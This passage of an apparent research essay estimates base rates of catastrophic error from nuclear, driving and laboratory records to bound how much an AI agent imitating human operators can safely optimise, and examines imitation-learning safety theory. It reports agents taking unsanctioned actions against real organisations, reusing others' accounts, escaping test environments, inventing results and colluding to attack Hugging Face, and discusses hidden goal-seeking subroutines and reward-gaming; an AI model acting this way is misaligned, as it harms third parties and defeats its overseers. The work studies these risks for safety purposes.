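Earlier NRC guidance had suggested the same minimum, one in 100,000, for the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence. The people who wrote it told Whaley and colleagues that they had mainly wanted analysts to look for dependence between the errors, and that they accepted lower values when there were good reasons to consider the errors independent. Many analysts nevertheless treated the minimum as fixed.

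EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities, proposed minimum probabilities of human failure in *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010). For a simple task, it suggested one in 10,000 when operators are short of time or may be distracted, and one in 100,000 when they have plenty of time and know the task well. It allowed one in a million only where failure was nearly inconceivable. In an informal survey of six utilities, the minimum for combined errors ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 2 million, and some utilities set none. EPRI concedes that no existing approach is based on objective evidence. The minimum is meant to account for causes nobody has thought of, so it cannot be calculated from a model of known causes.

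Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe a newer EPRI method in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. Analysts look for a shared cause that could make a group of actions fail together, and give that cause its own probability. They also add a separate event for dependence that the analysis has missed. One shared cause is a crew that pursues the wrong priorities. For long emergencies, the 2010 guidance would allow a value of one in 100,000, but Thornsbury and colleagues recommend one in 20,000 because the uncertainty is so large. When there is less than an hour to recover, they recommend one in 2,000.

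These nuclear minimums apply only once something has gone wrong and the operators have to respond. If a server operator faces a comparable situation once in 1,000 decisions and then fails with a probability of one in 100,000, p is one in 100 million per decision and the budget is 6.6 bits. Using one in 100,000 as p for every decision would rule out any selection in the server example, because it is ten times the owner's tolerance.

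The owner can measure how often such situations arise, so part of the problem now depends on a rate high enough to count. This is the most useful thing HRA offers here. The resulting budget assumes that the agent faces the same mix of situations as the operators. There is no budget within the dangerous situations, so the owner might do better to let the agent select freely in ordinary work and hand the dangerous cases to people.

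### Driving, the best-measured case

Accident rates for driving can be estimated without an event tree because governments count the accidents and estimate the miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, reported 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023 and estimated 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. At the 2024 rate, a ten-mile trip carries about a one-in-8-million chance of a death. In 2023, crashes also injured about 2.4 million people, or 75 per 100 million miles.

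Less serious crashes provide more data but are harder to count completely. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (2023), NHTSA estimated that police receive no report of 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage. Correcting for this multiplies the injury crash rate by about 1.5 and the property damage rate by 2.5, so a selecting system would lose about 0.6 and 1.3 bits, respectively. The results of Bishop's proposal to count crashes instead of deaths therefore depend on how many crashes go unrecorded.

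The published human benchmarks for driverless cars also differ because they count different things. Waymo compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with a human benchmark of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. The national figure above is 0.75 injured people per million miles, less than a third as high. Waymo's benchmark counts every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice, and it covers the cities where Waymo operated instead of the whole country with its long stretches of quiet highway. Using the national figure as the rate for city driving could overstate the budget by nearly two bits.

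A high estimate of the human crash rate makes a driverless car look safer by comparison, but it leaves less room for a system that selects among human driving choices. A developer who wants to show that a car is safer than human drivers therefore has a reason to prefer a high estimate, even though it would worry a cautious owner of a selecting system.

The benchmark rate also depends on which drivers it includes. About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. If sober drivers cover nearly all the miles, the death rate without these crashes is roughly 70% of the average. A system that learns only from sober drivers would gain about half a bit, if someone can identify those drivers in the data.

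### What the statistics leave out

All the failures in the Halden study were failures to do something in time, such as isolating a steam generator or lowering the pressure. A system that selects actions raises a different concern, that it will actively do something harmful. The nuclear literature covers harmful actions less well. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) observed in *INTENT* that risk assessments usually left out errors that come from bad decisions, partly because analysts found them hard to imagine and had no method for estimating them from existing data.

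THERP assumes that operators mean well, so it leaves out deliberate harm. Suppose that each year, at one company in a thousand, an angry administrator wipes the servers beyond recovery. If each company makes 10,000 decisions per year, sabotage happens once in 10 million decisions. If honest mistakes cause a loss once in 100 million decisions, adding sabotage reduces the budget from 6.6 bits to 3.2. Simulator tests of operators' skill would not reveal this risk, because saboteurs may be competent.

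Safeguards are also less effective against someone who knows them. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit, using a door that had been strengthened to keep hijackers out, and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. For sabotage by an insider, the row for complete dependence is probably the right one, unless the insider cannot reach the safeguard. The owner can't leave such acts out of the human rate just because the handbook does, though whether a model trained on operators' behaviour would reproduce them is a separate question.

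The recorded rates also include help from colleagues. If a colleague stops 99% of an operator's irreversible deletions in time, an agent that imitates the operator but works without the colleague has a hundred times the recorded loss rate. The owner could keep the colleague, but an agent that finishes a deletion in seconds leaves no time to step in. The crews at Halden recovered because the accident developed slowly enough to give them new information. Thornsbury and colleagues allow a tenfold reduction for the arrival of extra staff, but only in emergencies that leave more than an hour for recovery.

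When no human has done a task, an analyst has no opportunities for error to count and has to borrow a nominal value from a task that seems similar. The Halden teams disagreed by up to a factor of 100 even about emergencies in a familiar type of plant. Suppose an agent reorganises the storage of 10,000 customers in one night. THERP has a value for skipping a step on a checklist, but none for applying one mistaken rule to every customer before anyone can intervene.

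## Rates from incident records and near misses

The server company's own records are too short to contain an irreversible data loss, but the combined records of a whole industry may contain several. Suppose 5,000 similar companies pool ten years of records. Their operators made 500 million decisions and reported five irreversible losses. The base harm rate p is then the number of incidents divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of decisions over which the companies counted them:

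5 / 500,000,000 = one in 100 million.

This allows the agent 6.6 bits of selection. With only five events, the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is higher, about one in 48 million, which reduces the budget to 5.6 bits. Errors in either of the two counts can reduce the budget by much more than this one bit.

### Missing incidents and missing exposure

Companies that lose customer data have good reasons to keep quiet about it. If they report only one loss in five, the true number is 25, p is one in 20 million and the budget is 4.3 bits. In general, if companies report a fraction f of their losses, the budget is log2(1/f) bits smaller than it appears.

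A second list of incidents can help estimate f. Suppose insurers know of ten losses, and two are among the five that companies reported. The companies' list then contains a fifth of the insurers' cases, which suggests that it contains a fifth of all cases. But this works only if the two lists are independent. Large losses tend to appear on both lists and hidden ones on neither, so the method usually underestimates how many incidents are missing.

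Incidents go unreported in other fields too. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, write that under-reporting is the rule internationally for infections that laboratory workers catch from the pathogens they study. An infected worker who never falls ill may not know there is anything to report.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an incident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report for the NRC by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), describes how past studies set the threshold for *core damage* in a nuclear reactor at different points, from water falling to the top of the fuel to the melting of the core. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, several analysts divided the number of reactor accidents worldwide by the total reactor-years of operation. One counted 11 accidents, including some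 at early experimental plants, in 14,400 reactor-years. Another worked from the same history but counted only three, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident. The first rate is about four times the second, a difference of about two bits.

Exposure is often harder to find than incidents. Public databases of AI incidents collect cases, many from press reports, but don't record how often similar systems ran without trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 incidents in which agents did things their users did not want, escaped from test environments or invented results. The rate would be one in a thousand if those incidents came from 44,000 runs and one in a million if they came from 44 million, a difference of about ten bits. A list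 like this shows what can happen, but it can't give a rate without the number of runs. A rising count doesn't necessarily mean a rising rate either, since people may be using more agents or looking harder for incidents.

### Reactor accidents, predicted and observed

Nuclear engineers have disagreed for fifty years about whether to calculate the rate of core damage or estimate it by counting past accidents. A *probabilistic risk assessment* calculates the rate from component failure rates and human error probabilities. In 1975, the American study WASH-1400 introduced the systematic use of this method for reactors. It estimated about one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, or 0.005 a year for a fleet of 100 reactors. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compared such calculations with the accidents at commercial reactors up to the end of 2012. The table combines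 its figures with those of Siu and colleagues.

| Rate of core damage | How obtained | Accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 | calculated | 1 in 20,000 |
| Recent assessments of American plants | calculated | 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Three newer designs, by makers or operators | calculated | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million |
| United States | 1 accident in 3,840 reactor-years | 1 in 3,840 |
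| World | 8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1 in 1,900 |
| World, counting Fukushima once | 6 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1 in 2,500 |

The American record is compatible with WASH-1400. The United States has had one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the study's rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is about 17%. The worldwide record is much harder to reconcile with the study. At the same rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76, and the chance of six or more is only about one in 7,000.

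The record looked more reassuring before the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and later at Fukushima. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article named after the study it assessed, examined the experience of commercial reactors, with and without US Navy reactors, and concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

Siu and colleagues object to applying a worldwide average to an American plant. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as interchangeable, whatever their design, site or decade. Even among American plants of one broad type, calculated rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Operators also changed their plants after each major accident, so the old rate may no longer apply. These are good reasons not to use the world average for a particular plant, but the rate calculated for that plant still needs support, and one American accident is too little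 data to confirm or refute it.

The rates for the newer designs are more doubtful. At one in 10 million, we would expect the world to have had 0.0015 accidents by 2012. Using a uniform prior and assumptions that favour the industry, Raju puts the probability that the true rate is this low at 4 in 10^24. None of the accidents involved the newer designs, so this figure shows only that reactors in general have been far less safe than that. Even when Raju assumed that safety improved exponentially over the years, the low rates were almost impossible to reconcile with the record. The newer designs may still be far safer than their predecessors, but so far only calculations support that, and such calculations have a known weakness.

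The weakness of combining the failure rates of single components is that failures can have a common cause. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju supposes that each generator fails with probability 0.1 in a year, independently of the others, which makes the chance that exactly 12 fail in the same year about one in 100 billion. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates of single components in risk assessments generally agree with operating experience. So the calculations seem most likely to go wrong where they combine those rates, or where they leave out an event that can disable many safeguards at once.

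The server owner faces a similar choice between a rate of one in 20,000, calculated for her own operators, and a higher rate of one in 1,900 from the industry's record. The difference is 3.4 bits. She could reasonably claim those bits if she can name what makes her company safer than average and show that it works. Without such evidence, the industry's rate is safer to use.

### Laboratory escapes of pathogens

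A second dispute concerns experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that such research would accidentally start a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research* reports their result as 0.01% to 0.1% per year for each laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did such experiments, started from the same data and concluded that his laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million, or 22 to 25 bits.

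Each estimate multiplies the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. The chance of global spread explains little of the gap between the estimates. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (Klotz, 2015) cites three published ranges for the chance that an infection in the community becomes a pandemic: 5–60%, 5–15% and 1–30%. The lowest and highest of these figures, 1% and 60%, differ by a factor of 60, which is only about six bits.

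The first factor depends partly on the unit of exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range per laboratory-year implies roughly one infection in 500 laboratory-years. They also used records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose staff had three known infections in 634,500 hours of work at biosafety level 3. That is about a 1% chance of infection per full working year of 2,000 hours. Multiplying by 5–60% gives a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year, several times higher than their range for a whole laboratory. In their reply to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer to measure exposure in hours worked, because people vary greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory.

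Fouchier relied on incident reports that American laboratories sent to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 2004 to 2010. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argues that these reports reflect current safety practice better than older accident data. The reports contain no accidental viral infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby use the rule of three to argue that a record without infections does not show that the rate is zero. Such a record alone would have to cover about 100 billion laboratory-years to support a rate of one in 33 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that workers did catch viruses in comparable laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

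Most of the gap must therefore come from the extra precautions at Fouchier's laboratory. He listed several improvements on standard practice and said they made infection and escape much less likely. Lipsitch and Inglesby questioned that claim. Lowering a rate by a factor of 10 million would take about seven safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold and fail independently. But some safeguards against escape can fail for the same reason. For example, a worker who does not realise she has been exposed will neither stay at home nor ask for antiviral drugs.

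Fouchier was right that a better laboratory should have a lower rate than the average one, but his figure depends almost entirely on reductions that nobody has measured. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate relies mainly on recorded infections. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a third estimate, closer to theirs, from a report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It puts the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The low end is more than 600,000 times Fouchier's rate, though it covers the whole country's research rather than one laboratory's.

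### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that would have been a catastrophe if one or more further safeguards had failed. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so a record that contains no catastrophe may still contain enough of them to estimate a rate. Each near miss i gets a weight c(i), the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed. The estimated rate is

p ≈ [c(1) + c(2) + … + c(m)] / exposure.

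This works because every catastrophe has to pass through the near-miss stage. Suppose the server company finds ten wrong deletions among its 100,000 decisions, and backups reversed all ten. If one restore in 10,000 fails, each deletion has a weight of 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 100,000 decisions gives a p of one in 100 million. The clean record alone gave an upper bound of three in 100,000.

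The NRC has run a programme of this kind since 1979. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) says its main aim is to evaluate the combined risk from all operating plants over a given period. Analysts take a reported event and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken for six months. The analyst sets the pump's chance of working to zero in the plant's risk model and calculates how much the probability of core damage rises.

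An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that analysts screened 165 event reports from 2024 and selected 24 for analysis. Nine of these were precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection finding. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since it began.

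Those 74 events contain less information than 74 equally weighted events would, because two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. If those two have equal weights and the other 72 share the rest equally, the sum is about as uncertain as a sum of five equal events. One bad case could dominate the server company's estimate in the same way. Suppose one of its ten wrong deletions happened when the backups were in poor condition and a restore had a one in ten chance of failing. That deletion alone would raise p from one in 100 million to slightly more than one in a million and reduce the budget from 6.6 bits to zero. An analyst who applied the average failure rate to all ten deletions would miss this.

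The weights also come from the same kind of risk model that the near misses might otherwise help to check. If the model leaves out a common cause, the weights will be too low. If it leaves out a route to an accident, analysts may not recognise events on that route as near misses. The estimate of p is therefore most trustworthy when people test the remaining safeguard often and under the conditions that follow a first failure. Restoring from a backup can meet this standard because engineers can do it thousands of times, but c(i) is usually a guess when the last safeguard was a watchful colleague.

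Near-miss counts are more useful for following one industry over time, as long as reporting stays the same. Hunter finds no significant trend in the total number of precursors over the decade, but notes that those with failed emergency diesel generators have become more common in recent years. A warning like this may be more useful to an owner than the estimate of p, because she can fix the generators or the backups before they contribute to a catastrophe.

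### From small harms to large ones

Another way to estimate the rate of large harms from a sparse record is to count small harms and extrapolate. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If the same ratio held for servers, 300 harmless deletions would indicate about one serious loss.

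But the ratio depends on what keeps a small harm from becoming a large one, and this varies between workplaces and types of accident. An operator who often deletes temporary files by mistake may never come close to deleting the customer database. Training could halve the number of trivial mistakes and leave the serious ones unchanged. An analyst using a fixed ratio would then wrongly conclude that catastrophes had also become half as likely.

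Reactor accidents provide a small test of a fixed ratio. Raju cites a common rule that a large release of radioactive material is about ten times rarer than core damage, but he counts five large releases among the eight core-damage accidents. If the ratio were one in ten, five or more large releases would occur in about one of every 2,300 sets of eight accidents. This result depends on how one counts. Most of the radioactive material at Three Mile Island stayed inside the plant. If that accident does not count as a large release and Fukushima counts as one accident, there were two large releases in six accidents, and a ratio of one in ten would produce at least two 11% of the time. The record therefore gives some reason to doubt the rule but does not refute it. Another reason for doubt is that an event violent enough to damage the core may also damage the barriers around it.

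A more flexible method fits a curve to the sizes of past harms. For many kinds of loss, the frequency of events larger than x falls roughly as a power of x:

rate above x = (rate above x₀) × (x/x₀)^(−α).

A small α means a *heavy tail*, in which very large events are not much rarer than moderate ones. Suppose that in 10 million decisions, companies have recorded 100 incidents that each destroyed at least 100 customer records, and that a catastrophe means destroying at least a million. Incidents that destroy at least 100 records then happen once in 100,000 decisions, and the catastrophe threshold is 10,000 times larger. With α = 0.75, the catastrophe rate is one in 100 million decisions and the budget is 6.6 bits.

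With 100 incidents, the standard error of α is about a tenth of its value, so anything from 0.6 to 0.9 is plausible. If α is 0.6, the catastrophe rate is one in 25 million and the budget is 4.6 bits. If α is 0.9, the rate is 16 times lower, at one in 400 million, and the budget is 8.6 bits.

That range also depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. The largest of the 100 incidents would typically destroy about 46,000 records, so the catastrophe threshold is more than 20 times the largest observed loss. Separate storage for each customer might make larger losses impossible, but a single command that reaches every customer could make a loss of a million records nearly as common as a loss of 50,000. A fitted tail is reasonable for sizes slightly beyond the largest observed event. For larger sizes, the owner needs to know how such a loss could happen, which she can't learn from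 the fit.

### Catastrophes that leave no one to count them

Some catastrophes would kill the people who keep the records. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of events that can destroy all observers, such as large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

A short calculation shows the effect. Let r be the probability of such an event in a century, and let it kill everyone with probability Q. Among worlds that still have observers, the fraction of past centuries with an event is, on average,

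r(1 − Q) / (1 − rQ).

If an event has a 10% chance of happening each century (r) and a 90% chance of killing everyone when it does (Q), survivors find such events in only about 1.1% of past centuries, a ninth of the true rate. If the event always kills everyone, survivors find none in their past, however common it is.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* argues against the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. Much of the disagreement is about whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose people find traces of exactly one such event in the last 100 centuries, and Q is again 90%. If they consider only the histories that leave survivors, the record is about four times as likely at a rate of 10% per century as at 1%. But at 10%, their chance of surviving all 100 centuries was only about one in 12,000, compared with 40% at 1%. If they also count their survival as evidence, what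 they see is about 1,250 times as likely at 1% as at 10%.

It seems right to count survival as evidence, because people know that they survived, and survival is much more probable at low rates. Evidence that does not depend on survival would help settle particular cases. For example, the Moon's craters record impacts near the Earth whether or not anyone on Earth lived through the larger ones.

This dispute has little bearing on data loss, because people survive it and can report it. But a more ordinary version of the bias does affect incident records. If half of the companies that irreversibly lose their customers' data go out of business, a survey of existing companies misses half of the losses and overstates the budget by one bit. The survival of the surveyed companies is no evidence of a low rate, because the survey could not have included companies that had closed. The solution is to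 start from a list of the companies that existed ten years ago and find out what happened to each.

### Agent incidents in 2026

Two incidents with AI agents in July 2026 show that dividing one count by another can give a misleading rate even when both counts are known. The first happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security exercise. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

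The overall rate of 8% (10 of 122 runs) is an average over seven models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. With a different mix of models, the same exercise could have produced almost any rate from zero to 21%.

The rate was also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs were not fully independent either, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but describes them as a few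 connected behaviours, so dividing 19 by 122 would give an even less reliable rate.

In the second incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. The agents influenced one another through the board, so their decisions to join were not independent, and the 58% is a less precise estimate than the sample size suggests.

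Statisticians have a formula for this. If n observations come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group, they contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations. With one group of 1,200 and a correlation of 0.5, chosen here for illustration, the result is 2. With a correlation of 1, it is 1. A single group does not even allow anyone to estimate ρ, because that takes several groups to compare.

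To estimate the average rate per agent, the owner should count all 700 agents in a correlated failure, but to estimate how often to expect an attack, she should count the failure once. Raju counts three reactors at Fukushima for the first kind of estimate, because all three contribute to the reactor-years in the denominator. The uncertainty in both estimates depends on the number of independent groups, so the precision of the world reactor record is better judged by its six accidents, with Fukushima counted once, than by its eight damaged reactors.

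Correlation also affects the tolerated harm probability. Suppose an owner runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. If the copies fail independently, at least one will fail about once in 1,000 days. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on the same day, once in a million days. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but an owner who could recover from one loss might not recover from 1,000 at once.

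Neither 8% nor 58% is an estimate of p in the sense needed for a selection budget, because these agents were not a reference distribution. Developers had trained them to complete difficult tasks, and nobody had chosen them as a trusted source of actions. Estimating p for a model trained only to imitate careful operators would require that model's own record.

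## Whether a model trained on human behaviour keeps the human rate

An owner who has a trustworthy catastrophe rate for her human operators can apply it to a model that imitates them, without waiting for the model to build its own record, only if the model is at least as safe as they are. Ordinary training does not ensure that.

### What the training loss misses

Developers train an imitator on situations that people faced, adjusting it to give more probability to what each person did. The *training loss* is the average of −ln M(a), where M(a) is the probability the imitator gave to the action a that the person took. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

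Suppose a model copies the operators' distribution D exactly, except that in a fraction e of decisions it does something harmful that no operator ever does. Everything the operators do then has probability M(a) = (1 − e)D(a), so the loss rises by

−ln(1 − e) ≈ e nats.

If e is one in a million, the loss rises by a millionth of a nat. But if the operators cause irreversible data loss once in 100 million decisions, the model's rate is 101 times theirs. In the server example, the selection budget falls from 6.6 bits to zero.

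The rise in loss would be too small to notice. If the loss varies by about 1 nat from one decision to the next, its average over a million test decisions has a standard error of 0.001 nats, a thousand times the rise. Even a more precise measurement would not show whether the model imitates people perfectly. People are partly unpredictable, so a perfect imitator would still have some loss, and nobody knows how much.

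The training record will almost certainly contain no data losses either, so how often the model causes one depends on how it generalises from other decisions. The same goes for sabotage by angry administrators. A perfect imitator would commit sabotage at the human rate, but a real one could do so more or less often with almost the same training loss.

### How far a small divergence can stretch

The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. The catastrophic actions are one such set, so

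model's rate ≤ p + TV.

The amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is the KL divergence from D to M, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the distance:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

A model with a divergence of 0.001 nats would imitate human behaviour very closely, but this divergence still allows a distance of up to about 0.022, or one decision in 45. Lowering this limit to one in a million would require a divergence of two trillionths of a nat.

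Pinsker's inequality applies to both common and rare events, and a tighter bound is available for rare ones. If people never cause the catastrophe, a divergence of 0.001 nats limits the model's rate to about 0.001. This limit is still a thousand times the server owner's tolerance, and the model with the added harmful behaviour shows that a rate this high is possible.

More demonstrations reduce the divergence, but slowly. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a bound on this divergence for a policy trained to copy an expert. Apart from a smoothing term, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, and it grows with the length of the task and the complexity of the policies considered. Guaranteeing a divergence of a millionth of a nat this way would take many millions of demonstrations. An owner who can't collect enough clean decisions to measure p is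 therefore unlikely to have enough to train on either.

Errors can also build up over a task. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an earlier result for an imitator that errs with probability ε per action in situations the demonstrator would reach. One mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it may err again. The bound on its errors over T steps is therefore T²ε instead of Tε. For 50 steps and an ε of one in a million, the bound is one in 400 instead of one in 20,000. A better training procedure brings the bound back to Tε, but only where the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

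### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose an imitator that avoids much of this problem by having the demonstrator act when it is uncertain. It starts with a collection of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes her actions. At each step, it selects every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with at least as much weight, including that model. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator has the demonstrator act instead.

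If the true model of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action by itself more often than she would. If it asks with probability θ, she then takes action a with her usual probability D(a). The total is at most

D(a) + θD(a) = (1 + θ)D(a).

Replacing the operator with this imitator raises the rate of catastrophe on any single decision by at most a factor of two, or one bit of selection. The rate barely increases where the imitator seldom makes queries.

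The theorem for whole histories is much weaker. Let P be the probability of some bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the leading set is at most

t²s / [ln(t²s/(27P)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/P)^(1/3)/3)]³,

where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³, A is the number of possible actions, and w is the weight that the true model had at the start. The bound does go to zero as P does, but it depends on P only through logarithms. Leaving the constants aside, an event that becomes a million times rarer among people, going from one in a million to one in a trillion, lowers the bound only about eightfold.

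The constants are also enormous. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate their method with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models of her and an α of 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this example is below 100% only for events with a human probability smaller than one in 10^(10^19). The imitator did far better than the theorem can guarantee, so the theorem is more useful for showing that such a guarantee can exist than for providing numerical bounds.

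The results rest on three assumptions:

- The true model of the demonstrator is in the collection. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic.
- α is well below w. The true model then stays in the leading set with probability at least 1 − α/w, but nobody knows w, and choosing a very small α to be safe means more requests for help.
- The environment is fair, meaning that neither it nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A server operator might break this condition if she decides differently when an agent wakes her at night than when she has followed events all day.

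### The case that imitators won't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation learning without assuming any particular algorithm. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. Taking control and then letting everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, so an advanced imitator, which should imitate humans well, should be unlikely to do it.

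Much of the paper answers arguments that something inside the imitator could pursue its own goal. In one argument, a subroutine predicts people accurately during training so that training leaves it intact, then acts on its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this subroutine only approves the output of the part of the network that imitates people. A constant "yes" would have the same effect, so training should gradually remove the subroutine. They admit that this reply is inconclusive and depends on the network's design.

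The loss calculation also suggests caution. Removing a subroutine that would interfere in only one decision in a million improves the loss by only a millionth of a nat, so the direct pressure to remove it is weak. One could also object that no human has ever had the chance to take total control, so there is no record of what people would do with it.

I find the argument fairly convincing against the idea that imitation would lead to extinction by default.

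This argument applies only weakly to lesser catastrophes, because it relies on the outcome being something no human has ever caused. People do lose data irreversibly, and a model that did so ten times as often would still look like a good imitation of them.

### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to the person

Developers use a KL penalty in fine-tuning to keep a model close to the one they started with. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an agent that stays close to a learned imitation of trusted people also stays close to the people themselves.

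A model trained on human behaviour need not keep the human rate of catastrophe, because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose operators never wipe a server, but the imitator does so once in a million decisions. The operators' divergence from the imitator is then a millionth of a nat. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the operators is infinite because it sometimes wipes a server, which they never do.

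The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose one program describes careful operators, and a second behaves identically until some simple event first happens, such as the company gaining its millionth customer, and then does whatever scores best. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. No record from before the event can change that ratio, because both programs predict the same actions until then.

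After the event, the imitator therefore still assigns a probability of about one in a million to pure score-seeking, even if no operator would behave that way. An agent allowed 20 bits of divergence over its lifetime can use them all to switch to score-seeking and continue it from then on. More training data hardly helps. As simple events occur in the data, they stop being unprecedented, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

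A ratio cap handles the switch better, since a cap of 100 limits the probability of this course of action to about one in 10,000. But that limit is a multiple of the imitator's rate, which may be unrelated to the operators' rate in a new situation.

The same paper includes an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the model the agent had to stay close to. When the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred Mixtral's own teaching to this agent's 89% of the time.

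With a limit of 10 nats, agents moved towards silence with moderate success. An agent under that limit can follow a pattern every time only if the starting model gives the pattern a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore their students in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. The inference is rough because nobody counted such conversations and the 10-nat agents were not always silent. The experiment does show an agent finding an odd pattern that the imitator rarely produces and following it routinely, but it doesn't test the whole theorem, since silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high score.

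They propose limiting divergence from the imitator that asks for help. That imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, as long as the true model stays in its leading set. Any agent within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person, and the same holds for a ratio cap. But nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large language model. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, although Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a catastrophe is possible.

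### When a good predictor leaves little to choose from

A participant in an online discussion of quantilizers pointed out that better imitation creates a different problem. A very good model of one person would predict her next action with near certainty, leaving the quantilizer almost no alternatives to choose from.

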